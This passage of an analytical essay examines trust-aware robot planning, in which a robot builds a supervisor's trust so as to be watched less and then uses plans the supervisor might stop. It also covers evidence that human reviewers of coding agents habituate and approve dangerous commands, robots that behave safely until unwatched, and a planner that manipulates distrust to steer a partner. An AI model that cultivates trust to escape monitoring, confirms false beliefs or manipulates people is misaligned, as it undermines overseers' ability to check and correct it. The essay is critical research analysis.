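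Pooling everyone's choices also mixes two patterns. Trusting people may watch the robot less than suspicious people do, or each person may watch it less as their trust grows. The planning model depends on the second pattern, because its robot raises a supervisor's trust so that the same supervisor will watch it less. The correlation would look the same if only the first pattern were true.

People also vary how much they watch a robot for reasons unrelated to trust. In an earlier experiment that Zahedi describes, 32 engineering graduate students divided an imaginary hour between monitoring a robot and grading exam papers for pay, in each of five trials. The robot took an easier but riskier plan if they watched too little, and the best choice was to watch for just under 20 minutes. In the first trial, 18 students watched longer than they needed to and gave up money they could have earned from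 grading, five came close to the best choice, and nine watched too little. Over the five trials, 15 students who earned well on average experimented with watching less, and took a large loss when the robot switched to the risky plan. They may have been testing how little they could watch before the robot switched, which doesn't require much trust in it.

### Experienced users of AI agents

Ten rounds with a simulated robot can't show what happens over months of real work. The best field evidence comes from coding agents, AI systems that write and run software for a user. Users supervise these agents by approving or refusing individual actions, such as running a command, and by reviewing the finished code.

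*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, compares new and experienced users of its agent Claude Code, which at the time asked permission before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. This is roughly the decline in watching that the trust model predicts. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong.

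Its own figures give some reason to doubt that. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%), but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and others because the user already had enough help. A turn without approval stops may also contain many more actions, so interrupting 9% of turns could mean intervening less often per action. People who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the tool enough to keep using it.

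The planning model assumes that a supervisor who is watching the rover will stop it when something looks wrong. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of requests to carry out an action. It also paid 1,053 professional testers to work through a coding session and swapped one permission request for a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because the article promotes an automatic replacement for human approval. Even so, the results suggest that people can review requests without noticing a dangerous one, and the planning model would still count them as watching.

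Users are much more critical when the agent presents a whole plan for approval, and they reject 39% of such plans. The trust-aware robot's supervisors never get to approve or reject a whole plan in advance, and see it only by following it step by step.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed finished code changes submitted by AI agents to public software projects. Each person completed at least ten reviews, for a total of 11,429. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Those who became more approving also tended to be those whose comments fell most. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so general leniency doesn't explain the rise in approval of the agents' code.

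Nobody has established whether the two kinds of checking decline together. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that a developer who reads an agent's code line by line may or may not be equally careful when approving its commands, and that there is little research on the question.

Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains their findings better than well-founded trust does, because a reviewer with good reasons for confidence could approve more code and still inspect it as closely. But inspecting less is also a sensible response to a more reliable agent, which weakens their argument. The developers updated all four main agents during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of whether the code got better.

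## Whether the trust is earned or exploited

Checking a robot less is sensible when it has become more reliable. In trust-aware planning, the supervisor checks less because the robot has kept to expected plans. The robot then switches to a plan that the supervisor may never have seen and might well have stopped.

Zahedi and Kambhampati, who co-wrote the planning paper, had already described a similar danger with Sengupta in *To Monitor Or Not* (2019). They left as future work the problem of a robot that behaves safely until its supervisor stops watching, then breaks that trust when the stakes are high. In their 2019 model, the plan that takes the robot less effort may actually violate the supervisor's safety requirements, whereas in the trust-aware model the supervisor is mistaken. The robot's behaviour could look much the same in both cases.

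### The assumption that the robot is right

Zahedi and colleagues address the worry in a remark in the planning paper. They assume throughout that the robot's model is correct. Given that assumption, they consider it acceptable for the robot to build complete trust, and they say a lack of monitoring "shouldn't lead to any catastrophic outcome". They immediately add that the assumption can be wrong.

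A great deal depends on whether the robot's model is right, because the robot plans from it either way. A rover with the new store and a rover with a faulty record of having it would compute the same plans and the same policy, and both would begin by emptying the store between samples. A Martian who watched these early tasks closely could not tell which rover was on Mars, because only the optimal plan would reveal the difference.

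The Martian learns more from results, but they accumulate slowly. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% or higher with 95% confidence would take about 300 successes in a row. Under the model's transition rules, trust rises from level 1 to level 3 in two tasks, and in the office game the robot uses the explicable plan for both. When trust reaches level 3, the supervisor therefore has no evidence about the plan the robot is about to use.

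Zahedi and colleagues would address this by making the robot less certain of its model. A robot that learned its model from data may already have an estimate of the model's uncertainty, or a designer can add uncertainty on purpose. The robot then has to allow for a small chance of failing while nobody watches. They suggest giving that outcome a high penalty and having it cause a rapid loss of trust. With suitable values, the robot would no longer build complete trust where it isn't warranted, which would help prevent automation bias (relying on an automated system more than its reliability warrants).

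They compare this deliberate doubt to the off-switch game, a 2017 model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which a robot that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let that person switch it off. The parallel is only partial, because the person's decision in the off-switch game reflects knowledge of their own wishes that the robot lacks. A Martian who stops the rover knows less about the store than the rover does. Doubt gives the rover a reason to accept supervision only if the Martian is sometimes right, and the published planning model excludes that possibility.

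### How large the penalty must be

The planning paper doesn't work through an example, but the plan costs in its office tasks are enough to build one. Let q be the chance that an unwatched optimal plan fails, and L the penalty for failing. The optimal plan has a lower cost than the other plan but adds an expected loss of qL. It is therefore worse when qL exceeds the difference in cost, which is 9 units in task 3 (17 − 8) and 481 in task 4 (500 − 19).

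| Chance of failure, q | Penalty that must be exceeded in task 3 | Penalty that must be exceeded in task 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 4,810 |
| 1% | 900 | 48,100 |
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 481,000 |

With a failure rate of 1%, a failure in task 3 has to count as heavily as 53 runs of the explicable plan before the robot gives up its shortcut. If a designer set the penalty at 100 units, thinking that was stiff, the robot would take the shortcut in task 4 even when it was certain to fail, because 19 + 100 is far below 500.

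This calculation covers a single unwatched round. It leaves out the effect of a failure on later trust, which would make the shortcut less attractive and lower the penalty needed. It also leaves out the chance that the explicable plan fails. Including that chance would raise the penalty needed, because only the difference between the two plans' failure rates matters. If a fault in the robot's map affected both routes equally, no penalty would change the robot's choice.

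The tasks also differ in how risky the optimal plan is if the supervisor's map is right. In task 3, the optimal plan is impossible on that map and would fail, while the explicable plan works on both maps. The risk is lowest in task 4, which also has the largest saving in the experiment. Both plans work on both maps there, and if the supervisor is right, the shortcut takes 19 steps instead of 13.

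Whoever sets the penalty L decides how far the robot relies on being unwatched, and so how much trust it has reason to seek. But the penalty alone doesn't keep trust low, because a robot deterred from the optimal plan returns to the explicable one, which raises trust under the transition rules until it reaches the highest level. Suppose all the robot's plans might fail, so that it did better under supervision. Unless a plan actually failed, the robot could lower trust only by letting the supervisor catch it doing something strange. The shelf-picking robot could ask its supervisor for help, but the rover has no such action.

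### Comparing trust with the robot's real chances

The mental-model framework that Zahedi and colleagues developed with Erin Chiou offers a standard for judging whether trust is deserved. It defines trust relative to a contract, C, which is a condition that the person expects the robot's behaviour to meet, generally about the quality of the solution. The person bases the contract on their own idea of how the task should ideally go. They are unsure what the robot is like, so they consider several possible models of it and give each one a probability. The believed chance that the robot will meet the contract is

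P(Cᴴ) = Σ P(Cᴴ | M) · P(M),

where the sum runs over the models M that the person considers possible. Trust rises with this number, and it is appropriate when

P(Cᴴ) = P(Cᴿ | Mᴿ),

where the right-hand side is the robot's real chance of meeting the contract.

As an invented example, suppose a supervisor thinks a robot is 60% likely to be a good one that succeeds nine times in ten, and 40% likely to be a poor one that succeeds half the time. The supervisor therefore puts the robot's chance of success at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. If the robot is the poor one, the supervisor trusts it too much.

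The framework can also measure the loss from that mistake, because it models people as accepting a robot's decision when accepting has a higher expected value than refusing. If a success is worth 100 points, a failure loses 200 and refusing scores zero, the supervisor expects to gain 0.74 × 100 − 0.26 × 200 = 22 points and accepts. With the poor robot, accepting actually loses 50 points on average.

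Zahedi's dissertation describes the trust-aware robot in these terms. The supervisor gives the robot's true model a probability of zero because they are unaware of it. The framework assumes that people update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each model's probability by how well that model predicts the robot's behaviour, so a model that starts at zero stays there. The true account of the rover's store can't gain any probability, however long the Martian watches, until someone tells them about it.

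Whether trust in the trust-aware robot is appropriate depends on the contract. Suppose the contract is to reach the goal without wasting effort. A robot with a correct model always does this when left alone, so complete trust is appropriate and the supervisor starts out trusting too little. Building trust corrects that mistake, and the shortcut meets the contract better than the explicable plan did, so on this view the robot has earned the trust. This interpretation is closer to the authors' description of a contract, and it has the advantage that the supervisor would approve of the shortcut if they knew the facts.

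If the contract is to do the task in the way the supervisor expects, the trust-aware robot in the office game always meets it at trust levels 1 and 2 and never at levels 3 and 4. Trust is therefore highest where the robot has no chance of meeting the contract. A supervisor can have good reasons for such a contract, since they answer for the result, other people's work may depend on where the robot goes, and they can only check a route they understand. The game's trust score averages a rating of the robot's predictability with ratings of how far the student can count on it, so it does not separate the two.

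The way the robot builds trust can also be criticized, whichever contract applies. When the rover empties its store to satisfy the Martian, it confirms a false belief. The resulting level of trust may still be right, since the test compares only probabilities, but the supervisor misunderstands the robot and can't tell when it might become unreliable. A Martian who believes that the rover empties its store between samples has no reason to check whether the samples have mixed.

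The rover could avoid this by explaining itself, which in its first task adds no more to the plan's cost than the useless drop does. Waiting until the Martian looks away saves only one unit of cost, which hardly justifies leaving the supervisor misinformed. Silence is easier to justify when the explanation would be long or the supervisor wouldn't believe it.

### What people thought of a roundabout success

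Zahedi and colleagues tested the framework with 123 people recruited online. Each participant read about a robot and its task, completed a 15-item trust questionnaire, watched one of six videos of the robot at work and completed a similar questionnaire. The videos were meant to raise or lower belief in the robot's performance (whether it can do the task), process (how it does it) or purpose (whose goals it serves). The changes below are in standard deviations.

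| Aspect and intended effect | What the robot did | People | Change in total trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance, raise | Lifted a heavy block and stacked it | 21 | +1.14 |
| Performance, lower | Failed to lift the block and stopped | 21 | −1.47 |
| Process, raise | Put the most accessible purple block in a bowl | 22 | +0.97 |
| Process, lower | Moved red blocks aside to reach another purple block, then put that in the bowl | 21 | +0.65 |
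| Purpose, raise | Helped the participant's friend win a stacking contest | 20 | +0.66 |
| Purpose, lower | Helped the friend's rival instead | 18 | −0.15 (not significant) |

Participants in the process groups were told that the robot should always do its task in the easiest way. Their trust nevertheless rose after they watched a video of it doing the task in a needlessly long way (p = 0.02). They rated its performance much more highly after the video, by 1.21 standard deviations, but their rating of its process barely changed (0.10, p = 0.37). The team had predicted a fall in trust and then ran a one-tailed test for a rise, which makes the evidence look slightly stronger than a two-tailed test would (p of about 0.04). Zahedi and colleagues suggest that process affects trust less when the robot performs well. Participants had also never seen the robot work before, so any success may have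 raised their trust.

The result suggests that these participants cared mainly about the outcome, which supports the case that the trust-aware robot earns its trust. It also shows a weakness in the framework, which offers no independent way to tell what contract a person holds. If trust rises after a roundabout success, one can say that the contract was about the outcome, but if trust had fallen, one could have said that it was about the method.

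In the planning model's demonstrations, by contrast, trust falls whenever a supervisor sees an optimal plan. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because people who watched the video saw the robot succeed and couldn't stop it, whereas the model's supervisor stops the plan before it finishes. The surprises also differed in kind. In three of the four tasks in the ten-round game, the optimal plan looked impossible on the student's map, and in task 4 it looked only roundabout.

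Task 4 belongs to the top trust level, though, where in the long run the trust-aware robot uses the optimal plan about twice as often as at level 3. If supervisors let a longer route run to its end, seeing it might reduce their trust only a little, or even raise it. The exponential function suggested in the planning paper could represent part of this difference. With an invented decay rate of 0.1 per unit, the probability that a watching supervisor keeps their trust would be e^(−0.6), or about 0.55, after the six-unit surprise in task 4, and zero after an apparently impossible plan.

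The last row of the table is less reassuring, because trust hardly fell when the robot helped the wrong person. The questionnaire may partly explain this. Its five purpose items measure people's faith that the robot will complete its task. Neither they nor the four questions in the ten-round game cover whom the robot is trying to help, so a robot that competently pursued the wrong goal could score well on both.

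### When a planner gains by shaping trust

A planner can manipulate people without being designed to. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that scouts 15 sites for threats and advises a human partner whether to wear heavy protective gear. They compared the assumption that a partner who distrusts the robot ignores its advice and decides alone with the assumption that such a partner does the opposite of what it recommends.

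If a distrustful partner does the opposite of what the robot recommends, very low trust is as useful to the robot as very high trust, because the robot can recommend the opposite of the intended action. When trust was near the midpoint, the planner deliberately lowered it. This was quicker than raising it because a failure counts twice as much as a success in the model. From a trust of 50/(50 + 50) = 0.5, one failure lowers it to 50/120 = 0.42, while one success raises it to 60/110 = 0.55. When the planner assumed that a distrustful partner would decide alone, it did not manipulate trust.

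Guo and colleagues corrected the behaviour by adding a bonus for recommendations that turn out to be right, with the largest bonuses at the start. The robot then gave straightforward advice in most situations with several sites left to search, but still manipulated its partner when only one remained. With an accurate robot and a partner who really did the opposite when distrustful, the correction reduced the average mission score from −768 to −833 if trust started low, while raising final trust from 0.22 to 0.35. If trust started high, the score barely changed (−798 to −801).

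The rover has an incentive to raise trust, which makes its behaviour look more benign. But in the trust-aware model, trust can grow when the robot does what the supervisor expects, even if the expectation is wrong. The bonus in the scouting simulation rewards the robot for being right, whereas a bonus for trust itself would give the rover one more reason to satisfy a mistaken supervisor.

Kambhampati discussed manipulation before the trust-aware planning work, in a 2018 presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In the published version, *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, Kambhampati (2020) warned that modelling people's beliefs "can open the door for manipulation". The method that corrects a person's model through explanation could also move it towards a false one, as when a personal assistant tells white lies to get someone to eat healthily.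 The rover's useless drop similarly leaves the Martian more confident of something untrue, although the rover makes no statement.

Kambhampati's slides for *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* give another example, automated negotiators that misrepresent their intentions for material gain. The slides also call creating trust a "holy-grail" and list an agent's assessment of its own competence as one factor in it. The address does not discuss when a system deserves the trust it gains, but two works Sreedharan co-wrote do. The planning paper mentions unwarranted trust, and the framework defines appropriate trust.

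A supervisor can also guard against exploitation without knowing whether the robot deserves trust. Zahedi and colleagues' 2025 paper on monitoring looked for the least watching that would make the safe plan the robot's best choice. Zahedi reports an experiment in which 26 people supervised a simulated robot, and the half who received a recommendation about how long to watch chose better. The advice was sound and people were free to ignore it, so the experiment mainly shows that people will take good advice about monitoring. Such advice depends on knowing what the robot stands to gain from each plan, but it doesn't require the robot to be right about the task. However, a robot kept to the safe plan never takes the shortcut, even when it would have worked.
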